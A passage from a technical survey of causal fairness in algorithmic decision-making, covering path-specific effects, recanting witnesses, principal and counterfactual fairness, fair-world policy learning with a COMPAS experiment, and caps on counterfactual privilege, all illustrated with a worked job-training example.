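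The same problem affects claims that a fairer rule is available without loss of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the *fairness-accuracy frontier*. In one version, they judge a rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. The records determine the frontier if strict overlap holds and people with missing outcomes do not differ systematically from others with the same recorded characteristics. Without the second condition, the records only narrow the frontier to a range of possibilities.

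Even then, the records can sometimes show that an existing rule is not on the frontier. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants of a certain kind took out a loan and repaid it, and the lender rejected some of the others, so their outcomes are missing. A rule that now refuses all such applicants is wrong about at least 80% of them, even if everyone with a missing outcome would have defaulted. If this is true in both groups and such applicants are equally common in each, accepting them would make the rule more accurate for both groups and leave the difference in acceptance rates unchanged. Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to construct such a replacement whenever the data show in this way that the existing rule is not on the frontier. Their result has a legal use because United States employment law can forbid a selection procedure if an alternative would serve the employer as well with less discriminatory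 impact.

### Influence along some paths and not others

Path-specific fairness needs a further kind of knowledge. In a simple graph, group membership affects a caseworker's decision both directly and through qualification. To isolate the direct path, the designer considers *A*(*s*, *M*(*s′*)), the decision for someone who belongs to group *s* but has the qualification *M* that they would have had in group *s′*. If there are no other variables, the average of this quantity is

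$$\mathbb{E}[A(s,M(s'))]=\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}[A\mid s,m]\,P(m\mid s')$$

This formula, simplified from one that Nabi and colleagues use, applies one group's decision rates to the other group's mix of qualifications.

Suppose that last year caseworkers gave training places to 70% of highly qualified better-off applicants and 20% of less qualified ones, but to half of the worse-off applicants at both levels. Each group then received 250 places. If caseworkers had treated worse-off applicants like better-off ones with the same qualifications, the share with a place would have been 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% instead of 50%. The direct path therefore raised the worse-off group's share by 10 points and the path through qualification lowered it by 10 points, so comparing the two groups' overall rates would reveal neither effect.

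This calculation relies on the causal graph being correct. If an unrecorded factor such as family background affects both qualification and the caseworker's decision, the estimate is biased in the same way as the estimate of training's effect. The groups' qualifications must also overlap. If no better-off applicant lacked a school certificate, the records could not show how caseworkers would have treated one without a certificate.

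A more unusual assumption, which statisticians call *cross-world independence*, concerns two situations that can't both occur. The formula combines how a caseworker would treat a person as a member of one group with the qualification the same person would have had in the other. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, knowing one of these would not help predict the other. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) note in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that nobody can observe such mixed outcomes, even in a randomised trial. Imai and Jiang add that the assumption may not hold even when researchers can randomise the mediator.

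The assumption is easier to defend for a new rule than for the caseworkers' past choices. If the rule uses only recorded characteristics and perhaps a lottery, the designer knows how it would treat every combination of group and qualification, and no hidden impression can affect the result. The assumption becomes harder to defend again if the designer wants to limit the effect of group membership on employment, because that effect also depends on how employers behave. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids mixed situations and considers only questions that a future randomised trial could answer. In such a trial, the agency might change the group stated on some applicants' files while leaving their qualifications as they are.

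For some combinations of paths, no experiment could determine the effect they carry. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia and both remedies affect survival directly, whereas headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

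A researcher could estimate how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have needed without AZT. The data don't allow the same estimate for antibiotics, because the patient's pneumonia would have to affect survival as it would with AZT but affect the doctor's prescription as it would without AZT. The researcher would need to know how the same patient's pneumonia would develop both with and without AZT, and any study shows only one of these.

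Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness*, because it has to behave as if the cause had one value along one path and a different value along another. They prove that a path-specific effect is not identified if the cause influences such a variable along an included path and the variable influences the outcome along both an included and an excluded path. If the graph has no recanting witness and no hidden variables, the effect is identified, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also explains. With hidden common causes, a set of connected variables can create the same problem. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) calls such a set a recanting district.

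The proof uses two invented populations, each with three equally common types of people. A treatment affects a condition that each person either has or doesn't have:

| Type of person | First population: untreated → treated | Second population: untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent → present | present → present |
| 2 | present → absent | present → absent |
| 3 | present → absent | absent → absent |

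Two thirds of people in each population have the condition without treatment and one third have it with treatment, so every experiment gives the same results in both. But the treatment changes the condition of everyone in the first population and only a third of people in the second. Avin and colleagues add an outcome that depends on the condition along two paths, and let the treatment act along only one of them. The outcome then occurs with probability 1 in the first population and 5/6 in the second.

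In the admissions example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, educational opportunities are a recanting witness, because the college objects to their direct influence on the test score but accepts their influence through academic preparation. The college's check combines the opportunities an applicant would have had as a member of another race with the preparation that resulted from her actual opportunities. Even perfect records of everyone's opportunities and preparation would therefore not be enough to carry out the check.

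The college could make its question answerable by treating both paths through opportunities alike. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with four paths, two of which pass through the recanting witness. The effects along those two paths cannot be identified separately, but their combined effect can, as can the effect along each of the other two paths. The college would then have to accept or reject the influence of opportunities as a whole, which may not match its view of what is fair.

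Otherwise it needs stronger assumptions. Avin and colleagues note that the effect can be identified despite the witness in a linear model, where each variable changes in proportion to its causes. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists three conditions for identifying an effect that avoids a recorded witness: overlap, no unmeasured confounding and cross-world independence. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses *proxy variables*, recorded traces of unrecorded factors, to identify this kind of effect when there is also unmeasured confounding. An agency might treat attendance at optional information sessions as a trace of motivation, but it would have to defend further assumptions about how the two are related.

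### How many people an action helps and harms

Experiments cannot solve the recanting witness problem because they never show two potential values of the same variable for the same person. Principal fairness has this problem with outcomes, since it groups people by what would happen to them both with and without the action. The equal benefit constraint also has it when it compares the whole distribution of individual gains between groups. Requiring only equal average benefit avoids the problem, because an average gain is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the action.

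Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the chances of a job without and with training for some kind of applicant, and let *h* be the share whom training harms, meaning those who would have a job only if untrained. The share who would have a job either way is then *m*₀ − *h*. The share whom training helps is *m*₁ − *m*₀ + *h*, and the share who would have no job either way is 1 − *m*₁ − *h*. None of these can be negative, so

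$$0\le h\le \min(m_0,\,1-m_1)$$

For the less qualified worse-off applicants, *m*₀ is 20% and *m*₁ is 40%. Training may harm between 0% and 20% of them and help between 20% and 40%. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that every value of *h* within these limits is compatible with the same data. The agency's figures leave the following possibilities:

| Group | Qualification | People | Chance of a job without → with training | Number helped | Number harmed |
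|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off | High | 300 | 60% → 90% | 90–120 | 0–30 |
| Better-off | Low | 200 | 40% → 50% | 20–100 | 0–80 |
| Worse-off | High | 200 | 50% → 60% | 20–100 | 0–80 |
| Worse-off | Low | 300 | 20% → 40% | 60–120 | 0–60 |

These ranges are too wide to show whether the most-jobs policy treats the two groups' helpable applicants equally. The earlier figures of 82% for the better-off group and 50% for the worse-off group assume that training harms nobody. Without that assumption, the better-off group's figure could be anywhere from 47% to 86% and the worse-off group's anywhere from 25% to 57%, and both could be 50%.

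Data can almost never determine exactly what share of people a change of policy would harm. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines a website experiment in which half of the users shown each of two versions click. Switching everyone from one version to the other might change nobody's behavior, or it might make half of users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus proves that the data identify the share harmed only if, for each kind of person whom the change affects, the outcome under one of the two actions is certain. Recording more characteristics can narrow the range of possible shares. If half of the less qualified worse-off applicants had no chance of a job either way, and training raised the others' chance from 40% to 80%, training could harm at most 10% of the whole group instead of 20%.

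To obtain a single figure, Imai and Jiang assume *monotonicity*, which here means that training never costs anyone a job. Then *h* is zero, and together with overlap and no unmeasured confounding this identifies principal fairness. For the people whom training helps, the probability of a place is

$$P(A=1\mid \text{helped},s)=\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)-m_0(s)}{m_1(s)-m_0(s)}$$

where *m*₀(*s*) and *m*₁(*s*) are now averages over the whole group. The formula divides the extra jobs that the policy creates in a group by the number it would create if it trained the whole group. In the better-off group this is 90 out of 110, which gives the 82%.

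Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If training lowered the employment rate of some kind of applicant, it must have harmed someone. If the rate rose, training may still have harmed a few people while helping more. A long course, for example, could easily keep someone from applying for a job they would have got. Plecko and Bareinboim also doubt that the assumption helps a decision maker much even when it is true. The agency would learn how many people training helps, but not which ones.

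Benefit fairness avoids the problem because the expected benefit is *m*₁ − *m*₀ whatever *h* is. A lottery also avoids it, because a lottery satisfies principal fairness no matter how many people training helps or harms.

Even less can be observed when harms are separated by path. Yan and colleagues give an example in which a treatment leaves everyone's final outcome unchanged. In half of the population, its direct effect is harmful and its effect through a mediator offsets the harm, while in the other half the reverse happens. In the agency's case, some applicants might miss out on a job because of time away from job-hunting, but then get one because of the certificate. Under the assumptions for path-specific effects, the agency can identify the average effect along each path, but not the number of people whom each path harms.

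### What a person would have been like in another group

Counterfactual fairness requires the most detailed knowledge, because it compares each person's treatment with what the same person would have received in another group. In an example from Bian and colleagues, an applicant named Nancy scored 59 on an admissions test. The records show how men scored, but not what Nancy would have scored as a man. Causal benefit fairness requires the same kind of knowledge, because it depends on how ill a woman would have been had she been a man.

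A *structural model* fills the gap by stating how each characteristic arises from its causes, including unrecorded ones. Bian and colleagues assume that each characteristic is the sum of a part that depends on the sensitive attribute and an individual remainder, or *additive noise*:

$$X_j=\theta_j(S)+\varepsilon_j,\qquad \mathbb{E}(\varepsilon_j\mid S)=0$$

Here *θⱼ(s)* is the average of characteristic *j* in group *s*. If a person keeps the same remainder in the other group, the characteristics they would have had there are

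$$X_{s,x}(s')=\theta(s')+x-\theta(s)$$

If women scored 9 points more than men on average, Nancy's counterfactual score would be 50. Every woman's counterfactual score would be 9 points lower than her actual score.

The records can't show whether this is right. The equation fits any data in which the groups have averages, because the remainder is each person's distance from their group's average. Its main assumption is that this distance would stay the same if the person's group changed. Suppose women average 59 and men 50, and women's scores are twice as spread out. The formula gives a woman with 69 a counterfactual score of 60. A model that keeps her relative position the same, but among men instead of women, would give her 55. Both models fit the recorded scores equally well, but an admissions rule with a pass mark of 58 would be counterfactually unfair to her only under the second.

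The formula also assumes that the whole difference between the groups' averages is an effect of group membership. It does not work for characteristics that take only a few values. If the agency codes high qualification as 1 and low as 0, the group averages are 0.6 and 0.4. A worse-off applicant with low qualification would then have a counterfactual qualification of 0.2, which is neither high nor low.

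The agency would need to know how many of the less qualified applicants from the worse-off group would have been highly qualified if they had belonged to the better-off group. If the groups' qualifications differ only because of group membership, the number could be anywhere from 100 to all 300. It would be 100 if a better-off upbringing never lowered anyone's qualification. This is the helped-and-harmed problem again, with group membership in place of training.

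Coston and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason organisations that use risk scores rarely adopt counterfactual fairness. The available methods either exclude important characteristics, such as a person's history, or require a complete structural model, and the researchers did not know enough about child protection to write one. A designer can avoid writing a complete model by using only characteristics that the sensitive attribute does not affect, as Kusner and colleagues propose. This requires knowing which arrows leave the attribute in the causal graph, but not how each person would have changed if their attribute had been different.

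The table below lists what the agency would need in order to check a policy against each criterion.

| Criterion | What the agency must know | Assumptions that identify it | Whether data can test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal training rates | Each applicant's group and the policy's decision | None | No test needed |
| Counterfactual equalized odds and predictive parity | Average outcome after training for each kind of applicant | No unmeasured confounding, and overlap for training | Overlap yes, confounding no |
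| Benefit fairness and equal average benefit | Average outcomes with and without training | No unmeasured confounding, and overlap for both actions | Overlap yes, confounding no |
| Path-specific fairness | Decisions if the sensitive attribute changed along some paths only | A correct causal graph with no recanting witness, no unmeasured confounding along the paths, overlap, and cross-world independence | Data can contradict parts of the graph, but cannot test cross-world independence |
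| Principal fairness | How outcomes with and without training go together in the same people | The assumptions for benefit fairness, plus monotonicity | Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each person's characteristics in another group | A structural model, such as additive noise | Data can reject some models, but models that fit equally well can disagree about individuals |

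## Blocking the influence of race or sex on the decision

If a designer can identify from the records how much of a sensitive attribute's effect runs along each path of the causal graph, they can require the effect along unacceptable paths to be zero and look for the best policy that meets this requirement. Nabi and colleagues developed this approach in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* to prevent two kinds of unfairness at once. A policy learned from the records may repeat past discrimination reflected in them, and it may also add discrimination of its own, for example by using race directly.

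### Marking the impermissible paths

The main example is the child-abuse hotline. In the graph, *S* is the family's race and *X* is background information that race does not affect. *M* stands for facts that race may affect, such as a parent's record of drug use. *A* is the screener's decision whether to send a caseworker. The two outcomes are whether the authorities separate the child from the family and whether the child ends up in hospital. The designer combines these into a single score, *Y*.

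The designer then marks the paths along which race should have no influence. For the screener's decision, this might be only the direct arrow from race, if the facts in *M* really do predict abuse. For separation from the family, Nabi and colleagues think that both the direct arrow from race and the path through the screener's decision are arguably unacceptable. They leave the final choice to policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and the public. With these paths marked, the two unfair effects are

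$$\mathbb{E}[A(s,M(s'))]-\mathbb{E}[A(s')]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y(s,M(s'))]-\mathbb{E}[Y(s')]$$

The first is the change in the chance of a visit if screeners treated families from group *s′* as members of group *s*, while the facts in *M* stayed the same. The second is the change in the outcome if everyone who deals with these families did the same.

### Finding the nearest fair world

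The next step is to imagine a population in which both effects are zero but which otherwise resembles the real one as closely as possible. Nabi and colleagues call this a *fair world*. If *p* is the real distribution of all the variables, the fair world is the distribution *q* with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from *p* among those in which the unfair effects are zero:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

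The divergence is zero if *q* matches the real distribution, and large if kinds of cases that are common in reality are rare under *q*. In practice, the designer chooses the statistical models that best fit the records while keeping the estimated unfair effects within a small tolerance of zero.

Nabi and colleagues change only two of these models, the one for the attribute, *p(S | X)*, and the one for the mediators, *p(M | S,X)*. They can do this because one way of estimating the unfair effects needs no other models. For the effect on decisions, the estimate is

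$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\frac{\mathbb{1}[S_i=s]}{p(S_i\mid X_i)}\,\frac{p(M_i\mid s',X_i)}{p(M_i\mid s,X_i)}-\frac{\mathbb{1}[S_i=s']}{p(S_i\mid X_i)}\right\}A_i$$

The first term reweights members of group *s* so that their mediators are distributed like those of group *s′*. The second term subtracts the actual decision rate in group *s′*.

In the earlier example, the job-training agency's caseworkers trained 70% of highly qualified better-off applicants and 20% of less qualified ones. They trained half of the worse-off applicants at each level. The direct effect was 10 points in the worse-off group's favour. The formula gives the same figure by weighting each less qualified better-off applicant by 1.5 and each highly qualified better-off applicant by two thirds.

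If the agency wants to remove only the direct effect, and may change only the models for group and qualification, it has to imagine a worse-off group in which 60% of people are highly qualified instead of 40%. The better-off group's training rates would then give 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, and the direct effect would be zero. The caseworkers in this fair world still treat equally qualified people differently. They favour better-off applicants when qualification is high and worse-off applicants when it is low, and the two differences cancel out.

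If caseworkers trained 40% of worse-off applicants at both levels, the direct effect would also be zero, and this fair world would be closer to the real one, with a divergence of about 0.010 instead of 0.041. But the agency is about to replace the caseworkers' rule, so a fair world that depends on changing that rule would be of little use. Nabi and colleagues therefore leave the decision model alone, so that the designer can choose any rule. They also leave the outcome model alone, because the designer can't control how outcomes arise.

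### Learning a policy for people from the real world

The designer can now use standard methods to find the policy with the best expected outcome in the fair world. One is *Q-learning*, which works backwards from the last decision. Suppose the hotline first decides whether to visit a family and then, after the visit, whether to open a case. For every possible history, the designer estimates the expected outcome of each option for the second decision and picks the best option. The designer then uses the expected outcome of that option as the outcome when comparing options for the first decision.

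The other method is *value search*. The designer writes down a limited set of rules, estimates the value of each, and keeps the best. To estimate a rule's value, the designer looks at past cases in which the decision matched the rule and gives more weight to those in which that decision was unlikely.

However, the policy will be applied to future callers, whose families come from the real world. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) explain in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* that there is no obvious principled way to work out which mediator values a particular person would have had in the fair world. The policy therefore can't use anyone's observed attribute or mediators. One solution is to average each action's expected outcome over all combinations of *S* and *M*, weighting each combination by how common it is in the fair world among people with the same background *X*. The other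 is to draw values of *S* and *M* at random from the fair world and treat the person as if those values were theirs.

Both solutions discard a lot of information. The agency, which has recorded only group and qualification, would again have to draw lots. The hotline's policy could not use a parent's actual record of drug use, even if the designer considered it an acceptable reason for a visit.

*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* shows that averaging can make predictions much less accurate. In simulations with 5,000 records, the mean squared error was about 1.0 without a fairness constraint and between 2.8 and 5.0 with one, depending on which variables the method averaged out. Nabi and colleagues reduced the error to 1.17 by fitting the model to the old records and new cases together and also adjusting the distribution of background characteristics. This version uses all the recorded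 information, but an organisation that receives cases one at a time would have to refit the model after each one. The researchers did not extend this version from predictions to policies.

### What the guarantee covers

According to the second theorem in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, both unfair effects are zero in a population that combines the adjusted models for the attribute and mediators with unrestricted models for decisions and outcomes. Nabi and colleagues take this to hold for any policy the designer chooses, and conclude that their method deals with unfairness in the records and the new rule together.

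That conclusion is too broad. If the agency gave every place to the better-off group, group membership would determine who gets training, regardless of the mix of qualifications. The proof assumes that decisions and outcomes depend on the attribute and mediators as they did in the records. It therefore shows only that the effects are zero in the fair world under the old way of deciding. Showing the same for a new policy requires a separate argument.

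For a single decision, averaging ensures that race has no effect in the real world too, because the resulting rule never uses a person's race or mediators. This is more than the designer asked for, because it also blocks the path through the mediators that the designer was willing to accept. With several decisions, the protection is weaker because later decisions can depend on earlier results that race has affected.

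Averaging does not protect outcomes in this way. If the agency drew lots, 40% of the worse-off group would have a job, compared with 57% of better-off applicants with the same mix of qualifications. Group membership would therefore still make a 17-point difference along the paths that the agency wanted to block. If the agency trained nobody, the difference would be 16 points. No other mix of qualifications would bring it to zero, because better-off applicants do better at both levels of qualification.

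A critic could therefore object that a guarantee about an invented population is weak evidence of what will happen to real applicants. Nabi and colleagues answer that the policymaker does not control how outcomes arise, and that methods that avoid averaging or resampling typically offer no guarantee. They say that their policy, applied to new cases from the unfair world, satisfies the constraints in the distribution it induces, and in this sense can "break the cycle of injustice". But that distribution still contains the fair world's races and mediators in place of the applicants' own. Their answer is convincing for a single decision, where the rule does ignore race, but it does not show that race will stop affecting who keeps their children or finds a job.

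### The simulated and COMPAS experiments

Nabi and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 simulated records with two decisions per person. The unfair effect on the outcome was 1.92, and they limited it to between −0.1 and 0.1. They also limited the unfair effects on both decisions.

| Policy | Expected outcome with Q-learning | Expected outcome with value search |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 7.22 | 7.62 |
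| Fairness constraint | 6.10 | 6.27 |

The policy that generated the records had an expected outcome of 4.82, so the constrained policies kept slightly more than half of the possible improvement. How much improvement is lost to a constraint depends on how useful the discarded information was, and in this simulation the researchers deliberately made the sensitive attribute informative about the outcome.

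The second experiment used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants in the United States with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The data included each person's age, sex, race, prior convictions and whether they reoffended within two years. Nabi and colleagues treated a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a decision to detain the person before trial, and 28.9% of defendants scored that high. They blocked the effect of race on detention and on the outcome, except for the part that ran through prior convictions.

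The data had no measure of how good each outcome was, so the researchers defined one. Detaining someone scores −1, releasing someone who does not reoffend scores +1, and releasing someone who reoffends scores −θ. Releasing someone who reoffends with probability *r* therefore has an expected score of (1 − *r*) − θ*r*, so detention is better when *r* is above 2/(1 + θ). If θ is 2, the best unconstrained policy detains people whose chance of reoffending is above 67%. If θ is 3, the threshold falls to 50%.

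For most values of θ, the fair policy had a smaller racial gap in detention than the unconstrained one, but some of the gap remained. Both policies detained fewer people than the COMPAS scores implied when θ was between 2 and 3, and more when it was above 3. A court that used this method to make detention fairer could therefore detain more people of both races, depending on the value chosen for θ.

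Nabi and colleagues suggest that also blocking the path through prior convictions would narrow the remaining gap. But a rule that averages out or resamples both race and convictions can distinguish defendants only by age and sex. If they applied the method this way, the remaining gap must come from differences in age and sex between the groups, and blocking another path would not obviously narrow it.

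### Correcting predictions without discarding information

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, found a way to remove an unfair effect from a prediction while still using everyone's observed characteristics. If *ψ*₀ is the best unconstrained prediction, the one with the smallest mean squared error among those with no unfair effect is

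$$\psi^*(z)=\psi_0(z)-\Theta\,\frac{D(z)}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *Θ* is the size of the unfair effect, *D(z)* measures how strongly the prediction for people of kind *z* influences that effect, and *σ*² is the average of *D(z)*² over the population. The formula makes the largest corrections where they reduce the unfair effect most.

Suppose the agency predicts each applicant's chance of finding a job without training. It accepts the influence of group through qualification and wants to remove the direct influence, which is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 points at the worse-off group's mix of qualifications. The average of *D(z)*² is 4.33, and the corrected predictions are as follows:

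| Group | Qualification | *D(z)* | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off | High | 1.33 | 60% | 55.1% |
| Better-off | Low | 3 | 40% | 28.9% |
| Worse-off | High | −2 | 50% | 57.4% |
| Worse-off | Low | −2 | 20% | 27.4% |

Less qualified better-off applicants have the largest correction, 11 points. They are relatively rare in their own group, but the direct effect compares the groups at the worse-off group's mix of qualifications, in which less qualified people are common. Nabi and Benkeser point out that a correction can change predictions drastically for a few people and hardly at all for everyone else, especially when one group contains very few people of some kind. They suggest checking whose predictions change most, and considering constraints that must hold within each kind of person. In the table, the direct effect is zero only on average. Worse-off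 applicants have the higher prediction among the highly qualified, and better-off applicants have it among the less qualified.

A fair prediction can also lead to an unfair decision. If the agency had 300 training places and gave them to the people with the lowest corrected predictions, all of the places would go to less qualified worse-off applicants, whose prediction is 27.4%, and none to less qualified better-off applicants, whose prediction is 28.9%. Group membership would determine which of the less qualified applicants received training, even though its direct effect on the predictions would be zero.

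### Measuring the effect of one biased instrument

Before blocking a path, a designer may want to know how much influence runs along it. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, so doctors may miss a dangerous lack of oxygen. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimates how this error affects the use of ventilators in intensive care. It compares the treatment of Black patients with the treatment they would have received if their oxygen measurements had been those of white patients and their other test results had stayed the same.

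The researchers used 37,222 admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston. The path through oxygen measurements lowered the share of Black patients who were ever on a ventilator by only 0.21 percentage points in the first dataset and 0.46 in the second. Doctors may rely on other signs when they decide whether to start ventilation. The path had a clearer effect on how long patients stayed on a ventilator, adding 2.3 hours in the first dataset and 7.4 in the second. The researchers found that ignoring the other test results could exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction.

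These figures do not isolate the oximeter's error, because the measurements along the path also reflect the true level of oxygen in the blood. Part of the effect may therefore come from real differences between patients' conditions. The estimates would also be wrong if some unrecorded factor affected both the oxygen measurements and the other test results. A hospital that blocked the whole path would stop doctors from responding to oxygen levels that really were low.

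### Decisions repeated over time

When an organisation makes decisions about the same person every week, unfairness can build up, because the sensitive attribute affects this week's records both directly and through last week's. *Reinforcement learning* methods learn policies for such sequences of decisions. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness to this setting. The extended definition applies to every week's decision, and its counterfactual changes the person's group while keeping the organisation's past actions and the person's unrecorded factors fixed.

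Their example is PowerED, a programme to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers. Every week for 12 weeks, an algorithm used patients' reports to choose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a 20-minute call from a counsellor. Research suggests that Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons. An algorithm that did not adjust for this might give them fewer counsellor calls, even if ethnicity was not one of its inputs.

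Wang and colleagues estimate what each patient would have reported as a member of every group, and give the policy all of these values. Suppose a Hispanic patient reports a pain level of 4 and would have reported 6 if she were not Hispanic. A non-Hispanic patient in the same condition reports 6 and would have reported 4 if she were Hispanic. The policy receives the pair (4, 6) for both patients, so it has to treat them alike. The method also replaces each recorded result with an average of the results the patient would have had in the different groups. Each week's estimates build on the previous week's, so the method can follow the attribute's influence over time. Wang and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning on the altered records finds the best counterfactually fair policy if the estimates are right. *PyCFRL* (2025) is a Python library that carries out these steps.

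Wang and colleagues estimate the missing reports by assuming additive noise, so that each patient would be as far from the average in another group as in their own. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that a person keeps the same rank among similar people, which also works when one group's values are more spread out. This assumption still requires that each characteristic depends on a single unrecorded factor, and that more of this factor always means a higher value.

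Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the records of 207 PowerED patients. The table gives the share of decisions that would change if the patient belonged to the other group:

| Method | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uses the attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Policy leaves the attribute out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Additive noise | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
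| Same rank | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Random choice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving the attribute out. Matching ranks further improved fairness for education, ethnicity and age, but slightly reduced it for sex. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because sex had little influence on the reports, so errors in the estimates outweighed the benefit of the correction.

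The comparison also gives their method an advantage, because nobody knows what patients would have reported and the researchers calculated every figure from their own rank-based estimates. Simulations avoid this problem because the true answers are known. In simulations where the noise was not additive, matching ranks gave the fairest policy apart from random choice, and it became fairer with more people in the training data.

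The PowerED data provide little evidence on whether a policy can be made fair without losing its benefits. For each attribute, the estimated value of the best policy exceeded that of random choice by less than one standard deviation across 50 repeated analyses. The method also cannot yet account for limited resources, although the programme was meant to save counsellors' time.

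## Controlling outcome gaps with the actions available

If the job-training agency draws lots, group membership has no influence on who gets a place, but worse-off applicants are still 23 percentage points less likely to have a job afterwards. An organisation that wants to limit such a gap can constrain outcomes instead of decisions. The organisation only partly controls outcomes, because employers, schools and landlords affect them too.

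### Capping the advantage people owe to their group

Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, consider an organisation that can help only a limited number of people and wants to do as much good as possible. They extend counterfactual fairness from decisions to the results of decisions. For each person, they compare the expected outcome with the outcome the same person would have had as a member of another group, while everyone's decisions stay the same. They call the difference *counterfactual privilege* and cap it at a chosen value *τ*:

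$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i(s_i,\mathbf{z})\mid s_i,x_i]-\mathbb{E}[Y_i(s',\mathbf{z})\mid s_i,x_i]<\tau\quad\text{for every person }i\text{ and group }s'$$

Here **z** is the full list of who receives help. A person's outcome depends on the whole list because helping one person can affect another. The organisation picks the list with the highest total expected outcome among those within both the cap and the budget.

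Suppose the agency uses this rule and group membership does not affect qualification. After training, a highly qualified better-off applicant has a 90% chance of a job, 30 percentage points higher than a worse-off applicant with the same qualification and training. Without training, the advantage is 10 points. A cap of 25 points would prevent the agency from training any of these 300 people, even though they gain the most, and would reduce the largest possible number of extra jobs from 130 to 80.

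Kusner and colleagues illustrate the cap with two equally qualified people of different races and one subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with better transport. If the person from the majority gets the subsidy, that person will earn $100,000 a year five years later and the other $10,000, partly because people leaving the old neighbourhood push down property prices. If the other person gets it, the incomes will be $60,000 and $50,000. The total is $110,000 either way, so an organisation that maximised only total income would have no reason to prefer either choice.

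Each person's outcome serves as an estimate of what the other's would have been if their race were different. By that measure, the majority member's advantage is $90,000 with the subsidy and $10,000 without it, so any cap between these figures sends the subsidy to the other person. The comparison is rough because only one of the two has the subsidy, so part of the $90,000 comes from the subsidy rather than from race.

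The cap applies only to advantages. Kusner and colleagues chose not to cap the difference in both directions, since that could rule out a decision that helps a disadvantaged person just because that person would have done even better as a member of another group.

Their main example uses data on 345 public high schools in New York City. Hypothetically, the United States Department of Education can pay for calculus teachers at 25 schools and wants more students to take college entrance exams. In their model, the share of students who take the exams depends on a school's racial make-up, its counsellors, and the advanced courses at the school and its five nearest neighbours, where its students can often take classes. To measure privilege, they compare each school's expected share with the share the model predicts if its students were all Black, all Hispanic or all white.

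Without a cap, 23 of the 25 teachers go to majority-white schools. With a tight cap, they go to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools, and as the cap loosens, majority-white schools get more of them. The calculation assumes that no school initially offers calculus, and it relies on a regression fitted to existing schools. It shows how a cap changes which schools get teachers, but it is weak evidence about how many more students would take the exams.

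Capping privilege doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) applied the cap to newer data on 490 New York schools, with money for 100 teachers. They measured inequality as the sum of the differences in exam-taking between every pair of seven racial groups. This sum was 1.429 with no new teachers and 1.435 under the lowest cap that any allocation could meet. The cap limits how much of each school's outcome can be due to its racial make-up, but the organisation still maximises total exam-taking, and most of the groups with low exam-taking rates gained less than they would have under a policy aimed at reducing inequality.

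Bynum and colleagues then chose the schools that would minimise inequality directly. This lowered total inequality to 1.386, but the exam-taking rate fell by 1.35% among students of two or more races. When they required that no group be made worse off, inequality was 1.394, and exam-taking rose by 0.85% overall, compared with 0.95% under the cap. These changes are small, and the researchers did not test how much the results depend on the causal model. The method also selected a noticeably different set of schools when they divided students by both race and gender.

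### The moderation-breaking constraint

Bynum and colleagues' method compares outcomes across racial groups without treating race as a cause of those outcomes. Their model uses a school's actual racial make-up to predict exam-taking, but they never have to predict what would happen if the school had different students. Gultchin and colleagues take a similar view in their work on pragmatic fairness. Gultchin's doctoral thesis, *Causal and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), includes a later version of that work and treats the sensitive attribute as an *effect modifier*, a characteristic by which the effect of an action varies.

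Only the policy, *π(a | s,x)*, changes in these calculations. People keep their race, sex and other characteristics, and each action affects each kind of person as it did in the records. Unlike fair-world methods, this approach therefore estimates what a policy would achieve among the people who will actually apply.

Group membership *moderates* the effect of training if training helps one group more than another. To isolate this moderation, Gultchin and colleagues split the expected outcome into three parts:

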